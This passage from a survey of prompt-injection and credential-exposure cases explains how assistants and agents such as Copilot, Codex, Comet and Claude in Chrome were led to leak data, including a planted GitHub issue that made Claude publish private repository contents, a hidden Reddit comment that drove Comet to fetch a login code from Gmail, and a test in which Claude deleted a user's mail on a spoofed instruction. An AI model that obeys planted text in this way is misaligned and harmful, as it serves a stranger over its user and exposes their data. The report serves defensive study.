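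A list of approved sites preserves more of these functions, but a single bad entry can defeat it. Willison describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales contacts from Salesforce's assistant.

OpenAI chose to check whole addresses instead of sites. Its software loads an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address in public. An address that a model has just built from someone's inbox should fail this test. The agent must then try another site, or the user sees a warning. Links to private or very new pages can also fail, so users may see warnings about harmless links. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that the mechanism, Safe Url, also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. Safe Url can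 show users the information about to be sent and ask them to confirm, so they may now have to approve a step that earlier designs treated as reading.

Companies can also limit what an assistant searches. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. This reduces what a successful attack can steal, but staff have to label the files correctly, and Copilot becomes less useful for some of the company's most important documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend combining several such defences. Their comparison is theoretical, since they worked from public accounts and ran no experiments.

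### The same route in 2026

Researchers found several more leaks of this kind in 2026. The security firm PromptArmor described two, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* and *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data*. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) and Simonovich's December post *ReLeak* (2026) again concern Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Product | When | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, a mail assistant | Public in January | An image request that submitted the data to a Google Form |
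| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, linked to a mailbox | Reported to OpenAI in April | An image request that submitted the data to a Google Form |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search (SearchLeak) | Public in June | An image request through Bing |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | Public in December | An image address, a link to a saved file, and code |

Superhuman's case is the closest to EchoLeak. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one outside message led the assistant to leak dozens of other messages, including legal and medical ones. The company had approved a Google domain for images but overlooked the forms on the same domain, which store whatever a request sends them. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly, and OpenAI has fixed the one in Codex.

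Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link, which contained instructions for Copilot. The Next Web noted that the Microsoft address made the link unlikely to trigger ordinary phishing filters. The rest of the attack resembled EchoLeak. Microsoft's filter made images in an answer harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded them while the text was still appearing. Bing, which was on the list of approved sites, fetched the outside address, as Teams had done a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

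Rules about web addresses also had gaps. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it had received. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that an attacker could supply many complete addresses and learn private data from which ones ChatGPT opened. Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December. In July 2026 Willison described a similar gap in Claude's tool for reading web pages, which Ayush Paul had exploited to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by preventing the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which also makes the tool less useful for browsing.

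In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests that an agent should not open the same address twice in a session. This would make such leaks harder, though small ones would remain possible. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the company's address check and so may not use it. The Codex leak lends some support to this concern, because PromptArmor reported it about three months after OpenAI described the check.

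The team that found EchoLeak, now Cato AI Labs, also found ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, an unread email took effect when the user asked Copilot for something, and the researchers found three ways to get the data out. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that one of them bypassed a documented sandbox block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no attacks on customers. They concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft did have to block three more ways of taking data from the same assistant more than a year after it fixed EchoLeak.

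## The GitHub connector and the rules for access tokens

Developers keep their code on GitHub in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository, and anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in it to report a bug. Only people the owner admits can read a private repository. Many developers have both kinds under one account. GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant use that account to read issues and files and propose code changes. In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could use an issue in a public repository to make an assistant publish the contents of private ones.

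EchoLeak depended on gaps that Microsoft could close in its image filter and list of approved sites. In the GitHub case, the data left through a tool for publishing content, and the server and token both worked as intended.

### The Invariant Labs case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test on a demonstration account. The account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game, and several private repositories with personal projects and details about the owner. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, opened an issue in the public repository and planted instructions in it. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop app to look at the open issues.

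Claude read the issues until it reached the planted one, then followed the instructions in it. It copied material from the private repositories into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

By default, the desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does. An owner who read every request might have noticed that a question about a public game had led the agent to a private repository.

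The researchers describe one successful run and give no attack success rate. They used a 2025 model, and the later Trajectory Labs test suggests that newer models are much harder to mislead this way.

### Why GitHub could not simply patch the server

Invariant Labs called the problem a critical vulnerability but found no error in the server's code, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug in it. The server acts through the user's account, so it can reach whatever the user can. As with Hardy's compiler, every check passed, because the token's owner was allowed both to read the private files and to open the pull request. The harm came from combining the two actions at a stranger's request, which a check on either action alone could not reveal.

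The combination was possible because the owner had given the agent a single token for public and private repositories. Rehberger had needed two plugins to steal a ChatGPT user's email in 2023, but Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this server met all three conditions of his test by itself.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server, but GitHub could still reduce the damage. In August 2025, it began checking tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys. GitHub (2025) presented this as a way to stop injected text from leaking credentials. The check is useful because a leaked key can give access to other systems, but it would probably have missed everything in Invariant's pull request, because a salary and a plan to move abroad do not look like credentials.

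In 2026 the security firm Noma found the same weakness in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically in response to events such as a new issue. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, the agent fetched the contents of a private repository and posted them as a public comment. Noma used its own repositories and gave the workflow permission to read other repositories and comment publicly, without which it could not have leaked the files this way. Noma suggested that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when The Next Web published *‘GitLost’*.

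### The same issue under three grants

An attacker's reach through the planted issue depends on the access the owner has granted. The table continues with Invariant's example and assumes that the model follows the issue's instructions and the token allows writing. The last column covers the separate danger of a thief copying the token and using it without the agent.

| What the owner grants | What the planted issue can reach | What a thief with the token can reach |
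|---|---|---|
| All repositories | The contents of every private repository, with the public one as a place to publish them | Every repository |
| The public repository only | No private code, but the agent could make unwanted changes in the public repository | The public repository |
| All repositories, but only one in each session | The public repository, because the session began there | Every repository |

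A token limited to one repository gives the strongest protection because GitHub enforces the limit. In the forum discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir pointed out that GitHub already offers such tokens. The model could still follow the instructions in the planted issue and request a private file, but GitHub would refuse the request. However, the owner has to set up access for each project, and someone with twenty projects may well give up and create one token for all of them.

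The owner could also limit the token to a single private repository. The agent could still read the planted issue, since anyone can read a public repository. But it could not write anywhere on GitHub that a stranger could see, so the private code could leak only through some other tool, such as a web browser.

Invariant Labs recommends allowing one repository per session. Its product Guardrails inspects each tool call and blocks any call that names a different repository from an earlier one. The owner can work on any project without changing tokens, but an agent that starts by reading public issues cannot then read private code in the same session.

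This rule is more convenient than a separate token for each project, but weaker. The token still gives access to every repository, so the limit applies only to calls that pass through Guardrails. A tool that searches the whole account without naming a repository would probably need its own rule. The rule also depends on sessions being separate. If an assistant saves notes from one session for the next, planted text could reach a session that works on private code, although the agent still could not publish that code in the public repository during the same session.

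Invariant Labs says its rule preserves full functionality "within authorized boundaries". Those boundaries exclude some ordinary work, such as changing a shared library in one repository and then updating the program that uses it in another.

### Tool poisoning

In the GitHub case, the planted text arrived in the result of a legitimate tool, whereas in tool poisoning the instruction is in the tool's own description. Tool descriptions are in the model's context from the start, so a poisoned one can change how the model uses other tools even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. For example, the description of a currency converter could contain an instruction to read a private file and send its contents along with the amount to convert. The ChatGPT plugin AMZPRO showed the same effect in a harmless form in 2023, when its description made ChatGPT answer in English.

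The converter can cause harm without a GitHub token, because its description can influence how the model uses the GitHub tools that the user has connected separately. Withholding permissions from a suspicious tool is therefore not enough. Limiting the scope of the other tools' tokens still helps, because it restricts what the model can fetch for the suspicious tool.

The server supplies each tool's description, and its operator can change it even after a careful user has read it in full and approved the tool. If the app has recorded only that the user allowed a tool of that name, the old approval will cover the new description.

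An app can prevent this by keeping a fingerprint of the approved description, a short code computed from its text, and asking the user again if the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint covers only the description, so if the operator of a remote server changes what a tool does with the data it receives, the app has no way to tell. Skills from public marketplaces can also change after a user has approved them.

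The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that an app that installs a server on the user's computer with one click must first show the complete command it will run and identify the command as potentially dangerous. It also lists silently changing what a scope means as a common mistake. For example, a user may have agreed to let a program "manage files" when that meant renaming them. The service could later let the same scope delete files, and neither the token nor the consent record would show the change.

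### Who issues an MCP token and where it works

MCP's authorization rules govern which program gets a token and where the token works, but not the content of descriptions the model reads. In September, WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, described the revision of 28 July 2026 as current.

The rules build on OAuth and separate the server that issues a token from the server that accepts it. Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a desktop assistant that wants to read documents in a file store. An authorization server identifies the user, checks what the user has granted, and issues the token. This server may belong to the file store or to another organisation, such as an employer. The file store's MCP server only checks the token and its scopes, and applies any rules the file store has set.

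When the assistant first contacts the file store without a token, the MCP server refuses the request and identifies the authorization server to use. The user then logs in and approves the connection through the usual OAuth process. To exchange the resulting code for a token, the assistant must use a one-time secret to prove that it started the login, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

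An assistant may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could try to make the assistant hand over a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the assistant must record which server it chose and compare that with the server name in the reply. This protection is incomplete for now because the Model Context Protocol rules recommend, but do not yet require, that authorization servers include their name in the reply.

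The assistant must also state which MCP server it wants the token for. That server is the token's audience, and every MCP server must reject tokens meant for a different audience. Without this check, a dishonest operator of a weather server could try the token an assistant sent it on the user's file store, which might accept it. This protection requires an authorization server that can issue tokens for a named audience, and not all can. WorkOS adds that people still widely omit both naming the audience and checking it.

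Many MCP servers call another company's service. For instance, an MCP server for calendars may get its data from a calendar company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids such a server from passing on the token it received from the assistant. The server must get a separate token from the calendar company's authorization server.

The ban exists for several practical reasons. The calendar company might assume that the go-between had already checked a forwarded token. Its logs could show the requests as coming from the wrong program, which would make a theft harder to investigate. Forwarding can also bypass limits that the go-between or the calendar company places on particular programs, such as a maximum number of requests. If the go-between does not check tokens, a thief can send stolen ones through it.

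Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange data directly with the app should take their credentials from local settings instead. A developer who pastes a GitHub token into those settings is protected only by the limits chosen when creating the token.

### How MCP servers record consent

A go-between can also misuse a user's consent. Suppose many assistants connect to the calendar company through the same go-between, which has a single registration there. The user connects one assistant and approves access on the company's page. The company then stores a cookie in the browser so it does not have to ask again.

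An attacker can register another program with the go-between and send the user a link that starts a new login. The calendar company skips the consent page because it sees the same registration and finds its cookie. The go-between may then send its own login code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the user's calendar, even though the user agreed to only one assistant.

MCP requires the go-between to ask the user for consent itself, separately for each assistant, before it contacts the calendar company. Its consent page must name the assistant, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code. The go-between records the decision for that user and that assistant, in its own database or in a protected cookie, and checks the record before each new login. The address must match the registered one exactly, so an attacker cannot use an approved assistant's name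 with a different address.

A similar mistake lay behind three of the account-linking flaws that Luo and colleagues found in agent platforms.

### What the rules stop, and what they leave

These rules prevent several confused-deputy failures. A server cannot use a token at a service the token was not meant for, and an attacker's program cannot reuse the consent a user gave to another assistant. A calendar company does not have to trust a token that someone else forwarded. In each failure, a token or code reaches the wrong program, and ordinary software can detect this by comparing names and addresses.

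In the GitHub case, the owner's assistant used the right token at the right service. The attack would still have worked if the owner had connected through a remote server that followed every MCP rule. The authorization server would have issued the token to the owner's assistant, with the GitHub server as its audience, and the consent record would have shown the owner's approval. The scopes would have permitted reading code and opening pull requests, because the owner wanted the assistant to do both. Nothing in the token or the records shows whether a request began with the owner or with an issue filed by a stranger.

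Granting fewer scopes might have interrupted the attack. MCP's guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions, mainly for reading, and asking for more when a task requires them. If the owner had granted only read access, the pull request would have required a new approval in the browser. The owner might have wondered why a question about open issues required write access.

This protection can weaken over time. When an assistant asks for an additional scope, it should also request all the scopes it had before, so that earlier tasks keep working. An owner who approves write access for one task may therefore leave it available for later ones. If a server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the assistant asks for every scope the server lists. According to the guidance, the reason for this fallback is that a general-purpose assistant often cannot judge which scopes it needs,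 while the user and the authorization server can decide during login. But the guidance also warns that long lists of permissions make people abandon the consent page. Those who continue may not read the list closely, so the fallback seems a weak form of least privilege.

### Secrets in automated build systems

The automated build systems that test and package code after each change often hold passwords and keys. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Novee disclosed critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could let an attacker compromise a build system, steal credentials and possibly tamper with software that other people use. In June, Microsoft (2026) had described a related flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which hid secrets from the commands the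 agent ran but not from its tool for reading files. Anthropic has fixed that flaw. These cases can be worse than the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, because an attacker who obtains the key itself can keep using it after the agent has stopped. Teams can reduce the risk by keeping powerful keys out of any build job in which an agent reads text from strangers.

### Salesloft Drift: a theft without a misled model

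In 2025 attackers stole access tokens from the software company Salesloft without needing a model to follow a planted instruction. Salesloft had acquired Drift, an AI chatbot for sales teams, in 2024. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, and Drift stored the access tokens for these connections.

According to The Record, an attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025 and spent months studying the company's systems. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign, that between 8 and 18 August the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.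 Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Salesforce's platform had no flaw. It received valid tokens and returned the data they covered. An audience check would not have helped, because the attacker used the tokens at Salesforce, the service they were issued for. The attacker did not go through the chatbot, so neither a model that ignored every planted instruction nor a confirmation prompt in the chat would have helped.

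One break-in put so many organisations at risk because Drift kept their tokens together. The token managers that agent platforms offer also keep many developers' tokens together, which makes them a more valuable target than any single developer who uses them.

### Short lifetimes and fast revocation

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen access token is useful, so MCP recommends one. But many services also issue a refresh token, which software exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The Drift attacker also stole refresh tokens and might have been able to use them to get new access tokens, so a one-hour expiry on access tokens would have given little protection by itself.

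For apps that cannot keep a secret, such as a program on a user's laptop, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the app uses it. If a thief and the real app both present the same refresh token, the server can detect that it was copied. MCP does not require this for hosted services like Drift, which can prove their identity with a separate secret. That secret offers little protection if the thief finds it in the same place as the tokens.

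The issuer of a token can also revoke it before it expires. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This cut off every customer's connection at once, with no action needed from customers, but it came twelve days after the thefts began.

The response to Drift's other tokens was slower. In its first report, on 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's statement that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Revoking every Drift token when the first theft was discovered would have been safer, though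 it would have interrupted connections that later proved unaffected.

Narrow tokens make the decision to revoke access easier. According to MCP's guidance, revoking a token with very broad permissions disrupts all the work that depends on it. If a company has separate tokens for reading support records and sending mail, it can cancel one and keep the other. The company also needs a list of the outside services that hold its tokens. Google's advice to Drift customers began with reviewing those connections.

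Revoking a token does not protect data that has already been stolen. Some Salesforce records contained passwords and keys for other systems, and these still worked after Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens. Google therefore told customers to search their records for such secrets and replace any they found. The attacker had deleted some traces of its own searches, but Salesforce's logs survived and could help customers work out what the attacker had taken.

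A short token lifetime helps even less with a misled agent like the one in the GitHub case. The agent read the private repositories and published their contents within one session, while its token was valid. Revoking the token afterwards would stop the agent from publishing more, but the owner would still have to remove the pull request.

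## Browser assistants working in logged-in sessions

Unlike a connector, an assistant that works inside the user's browser doesn't need a token, which the issuing service could limit or revoke. The browser is already logged in to the user's mail, shopping and work accounts, and it attaches each site's session cookie to the assistant's requests just as it does to the user's.

Some of these assistants are complete browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, are extensions, small programs that add functions to an existing browser. Both kinds give a model tools for reading a page, clicking, typing and going to another address. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents the extension as useful for the many workplace systems that have no connector, such as internal dashboards and vendor portals, because it can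 use them through the user's existing logins.

A browser assistant gets the user's rights, as ambient authority, on every site where the user is logged in, unless its maker adds limits. People log in for their own purposes, perhaps weeks before they try an assistant, and never decide to give it the same rights. In Invariant's test, the owner of the GitHub account had to create a token and could have restricted it to one repository, but the cookie that keeps a user logged in has no such limit.

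### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin (roughly, a site's address) cannot read pages from another. If a user has Reddit and Gmail open in separate tabs, code on the Reddit page cannot read the mail, even though the browser holds the cookies for both sites.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts from reading other sites' pages, but it doesn't restrict users. Someone can read a code in Gmail and type it into a Reddit comment, and the browser will treat these as two ordinary visits. A browser assistant can do the same by reading the Gmail page into the model's context, then opening Reddit and typing the code there. The policy doesn't block this because the code passes through the model's context, so no script reads another site's page.

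An attacker who can steer the assistant with a sentence on Reddit can reach the user's mail, which a script on Reddit could not do. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call the same-origin policy and related protections "effectively useless" against such an attack. They based this conclusion on a test of Comet. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant.

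### The comment that took over a Comet user's account

In the test, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. Comet gave part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment.

After asking for the summary, the user did nothing further. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It used the address to begin a new login, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code. The assistant found the code in Gmail, where the user was logged in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

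Emailing a one-time code is a reasonable way to confirm a login when only the account's owner can read the mailbox. In this attack, the assistant could also read the mailbox, on a stranger's instructions. Accounts on other services that email such codes were probably at risk too. The attacker did not need a website, because anyone can comment on Reddit. OpenAI now warns users of ChatGPT's agent about a nearly identical case, in which a malicious comment directs the agent to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail.

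Brave reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A final test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published its account a week later. Testing after publication showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

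Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wanted browsers to treat page content as untrusted, check the model's proposed actions against the user's request, and ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending email. They also wanted agent mode kept separate from ordinary browsing, because summarising a Reddit discussion does not require access to a mailbox. Kaul Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of their recommendations in Atlas.

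### Attack success rates for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic began testing its extension, then called Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. In an autonomous mode, where Claude asked for fewer confirmations, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test before the safeguards were added, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer said to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation.

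In a smaller test of four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields that people cannot see, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) nevertheless called the overall attack success rate of 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". That seems fair for an assistant working unattended, since an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of users.

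Anthropic has since changed both the safeguards and the tests.

| Published | Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Professional attackers' texts in 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
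| July 2026 | The same | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Professional attackers' texts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |

The July figures come from a test of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which can also use the browser. The safeguards in that test are probes that scan what the model reads for signs of injection and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before the action runs.

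The two results for Opus 4.5 show that the attack success rate depends heavily on the attacks tested, so a low rate against one year's attacks is a poor guide to the next year's. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards had cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The safeguards available that November made almost no difference against the stronger attacks of 2026. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning settings and the grading method, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

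The newest results are better, even though the attacks are harder. No attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against three newer models, even without the probes and classifiers, so the company retired that test. In the current test, with all safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The company cited its improved defences when it declared the extension generally available in August 2026.

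The July test made 1,290 attempts against each model configuration. Even if every attempt had been independent, a configuration with zero successes could still have a true attack success rate of about 0.2%. Ten attempts in the same environment are not independent, so the true rate could be higher. On the other hand, Anthropic notes in its system card for Opus 5 that the attackers in its adaptive tests could refine their texts against the test scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot do.

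The rate per attempt also understates how often a persistent attacker can succeed. Without the added safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments, or about 9%. Rates varied widely among models of the same generation, from 0.93% of attempts for Sonnet 5 to 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that Opus 5's rate reached zero only with the added safeguards.

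### A click that no user made

These tests measure whether planted text can mislead the model. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security described a flaw in the code of Claude's extension that another browser extension could exploit without misleading the model. Many people install extensions, for example to block advertisements, and some can run scripts on the pages a user visits, including Anthropic's site, claude.ai.

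Claude's extension accepts certain commands from claude.ai. In April 2026, the firm LayerX showed that a different extension could use this route to give Claude any instruction, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine built-in tasks. Three are practice exercises for new users, three work on DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This was an improvement because attackers could no longer write their own instructions.

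Claude's browser extension started a built-in task when the user clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this, so another extension could simulate the click and start any of the nine built-in tasks. In one task, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Claude looks through the Gmail inbox for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links. The other extension could therefore act in Gmail through Claude even if it had permission to run on claude.ai but not on Gmail, making Claude its confused deputy.

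Manifold got the same result whether the user chose Opus, Sonnet or Fable. The model received a prompt written by Anthropic, so it had nothing suspicious to detect.

By default, the simulated click only loaded the task, and Claude asked for approval before it read anything, so a user who had not requested the task could refuse. If the user had turned on a setting called "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. No other remaining step required a real person, so the simulated click was then enough to make Claude act in the user's mailbox. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with approvals on and 9.6 with them off.

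The researchers also found that Claude's side panel would start in a mode without approvals if its address contained a certain setting. Only Anthropic's own code could open such an address, so an attacker could not use this directly. But if a later bug exposed the setting, an attacker could remove the approval as well as forge the click. The panel displayed a red warning banner, but only after Claude had begun working in that mode.

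Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed them. It treated the forged click as part of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second report as informational, because only the extension applies the setting, for tasks the user has already asked it to run unattended. That is a reasonable account of the second problem as it stood, but closing the first report is harder to defend because the researchers had proposed a one-line fix.

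Anthropic marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the version it had first reported. The Hacker News confirmed this by examining the extension. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a fix or responded publicly.

Anthropic's automatic approval, introduced in August, might not catch a forged click either. Its classifier checks whether an action matches the user's request, and a built-in task would probably look like the user's request.

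Other vendors had the same kind of problem. In September 2026, the firm Forever Security described how one extension with two common permissions could hijack the AI features of five products, including Claude in Chrome (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). Each product took commands from a single trusted website, and the extension inserted its own code into that site.

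The damage depended on what each assistant could do. In Edge, the extension could control the agent but could not read files on the computer. In Comet, it could do both. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. These attacks were demonstrations, and they required the victim to already have the attacker's extension installed. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described another case in November, in which an extension could reach Claude's desktop agent through a feature that Anthropic is retiring.

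### How each vendor's limits would have handled the Comet attack

The simplest limit is Atlas's logged-out mode, in which, according to OpenAI, the agent uses none of the cookies already in the browser. A mode like this would have stopped the Comet attack at its first step, because the assistant would have found a login page instead of the user's account details. It could not have opened the user's Gmail either. It would still have been able to summarize the Reddit post, which was public.

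But the user has to choose logged-out mode beforehand, and it rules out much of what people want from a browser assistant, such as answering mail. As a compromise, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* suggests running Claude in a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The Comet attack could not have obtained the code in a profile without access to the user's mailbox.

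With per-site approval, the user stays logged in to their accounts but chooses which sites the assistant may access. In the 2025 pilot, users could grant or revoke Claude's access to individual websites, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing or buying. A user who wanted a summary of a Reddit post might well have refused a request to open Gmail, but they would not have seen that request if they had already allowed Gmail for other work.

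The confirmation before publishing would then have been the last chance to stop the theft, because the code left the browser only in the Reddit reply. In Claude's automatic mode, now the default in its main side panel, the classifier makes most of these decisions. To stop the theft, it would have had to recognise that opening a mailbox and posting a reply are not part of summarising a page.

Blocking categories of websites would have made no difference here, because Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail fall outside the categories that Anthropic, for example, has restricted. In 2025 it barred Claude from financial services, adult and piracy sites. It still blocks adult and piracy sites, but Claude now asks permission before opening a financial one. Blocking financial sites can keep an assistant that follows a similar comment out of the user's bank account, but for many people the mailbox is at least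 as sensitive.

Some browser assistants hand control back to the user for sensitive steps. OpenAI advises users to take over the browser when entering sensitive information. Its Atlas browser also pauses on certain sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called this feature "Watch Mode". Google's Chrome asks before signing in with a stored password, and it tries to get permission for payments or have the user complete them.

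The Comet attack involved no payment and no stored password, so neither of Chrome's checks would have applied. A stricter rule requiring the user to complete every login would have interrupted the attack when the assistant began a new login to Perplexity. It would not have protected the mail already in the inbox, because the Gmail session was open. Watch Mode would have helped only if it covered webmail and the user was paying attention, and people who ask for a summary to save time are unlikely to watch closely. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting users to "carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times".

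Google's plan for Chrome goes furthest towards restoring the separation between sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two models. The first reads web pages and proposes actions. The second, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether each action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the unfiltered page text, so a planted comment cannot reach it directly. A proposal to open Gmail in order to summarise a Reddit post should have been easy to reject. The decision would be harder if the user's task involved both sites.

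Chrome also limits which origins the agent can use during a task. In the full design, some origins are read-only for the agent, and it can click and type in others as well as read them. A separate function, which does not see page content either, decides what access the task requires. For the Reddit summary, this function should let the agent read Reddit but not click or type on any site. The agent then could not open Gmail or post the reply.

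Google first released a simpler version, which tracks only the origins where the agent may both read and act. The agent would still have needed approval for Perplexity before starting the login there. But this limit would not have stopped the reply on Reddit if the user's request had put Reddit on the list. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before the agent sends a message, which might have stopped the reply. Chrome's check on web addresses, which resembles OpenAI's Safe Url, would not have helped because the agent posted the code in a comment.

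Limits between sites cannot help when the planted text and the private data are on the same site. In a webmail account, a stranger's message, the user's contracts and the button for sending mail share one origin. An agent that answers mail needs to read and write there, so Chrome has to rely on a detector for planted instructions, the critic, and a confirmation before the message is sent.

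## Agent skills that leak or steal credentials

A skill gives an agent instructions for a particular job, such as editing Word documents or posting to a team chat. The agent follows them with whatever access it already has, which on a developer's computer may include cloud keys, saved passwords and private code. A badly written skill can expose those credentials by accident, and a malicious one can steal them.

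Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. OpenAI adopted it within weeks, as Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Skills That Don't Exist*. SkillsMP, a site that collects skills from public GitHub repositories, listed about 170,000 in February 2026 and more than 1.7 million later that year.

### How an agent loads a skill

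At the start of a session, the agent's software puts the name, location and short description of each installed skill into the system message. The model reads the full instructions, stored in a file called SKILL.md, only when a task seems to need the skill, so long instructions don't take up space in the context until then.

A skill's instructions often have the agent run scripts from the same folder. These scripts run on the user's computer and automatically have the user's rights (ambient authority). They can open settings files, read the API keys that many programs keep in environment variables, and contact outside servers. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026), installing a skill typically grants all of this access with little checking.

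### A file made of instructions

Many defences against prompt injection, including Microsoft's Spotlighting, rely on the rule that the model should not obey instructions it finds in data. This rule makes sense for an email, which the assistant should read and report on.

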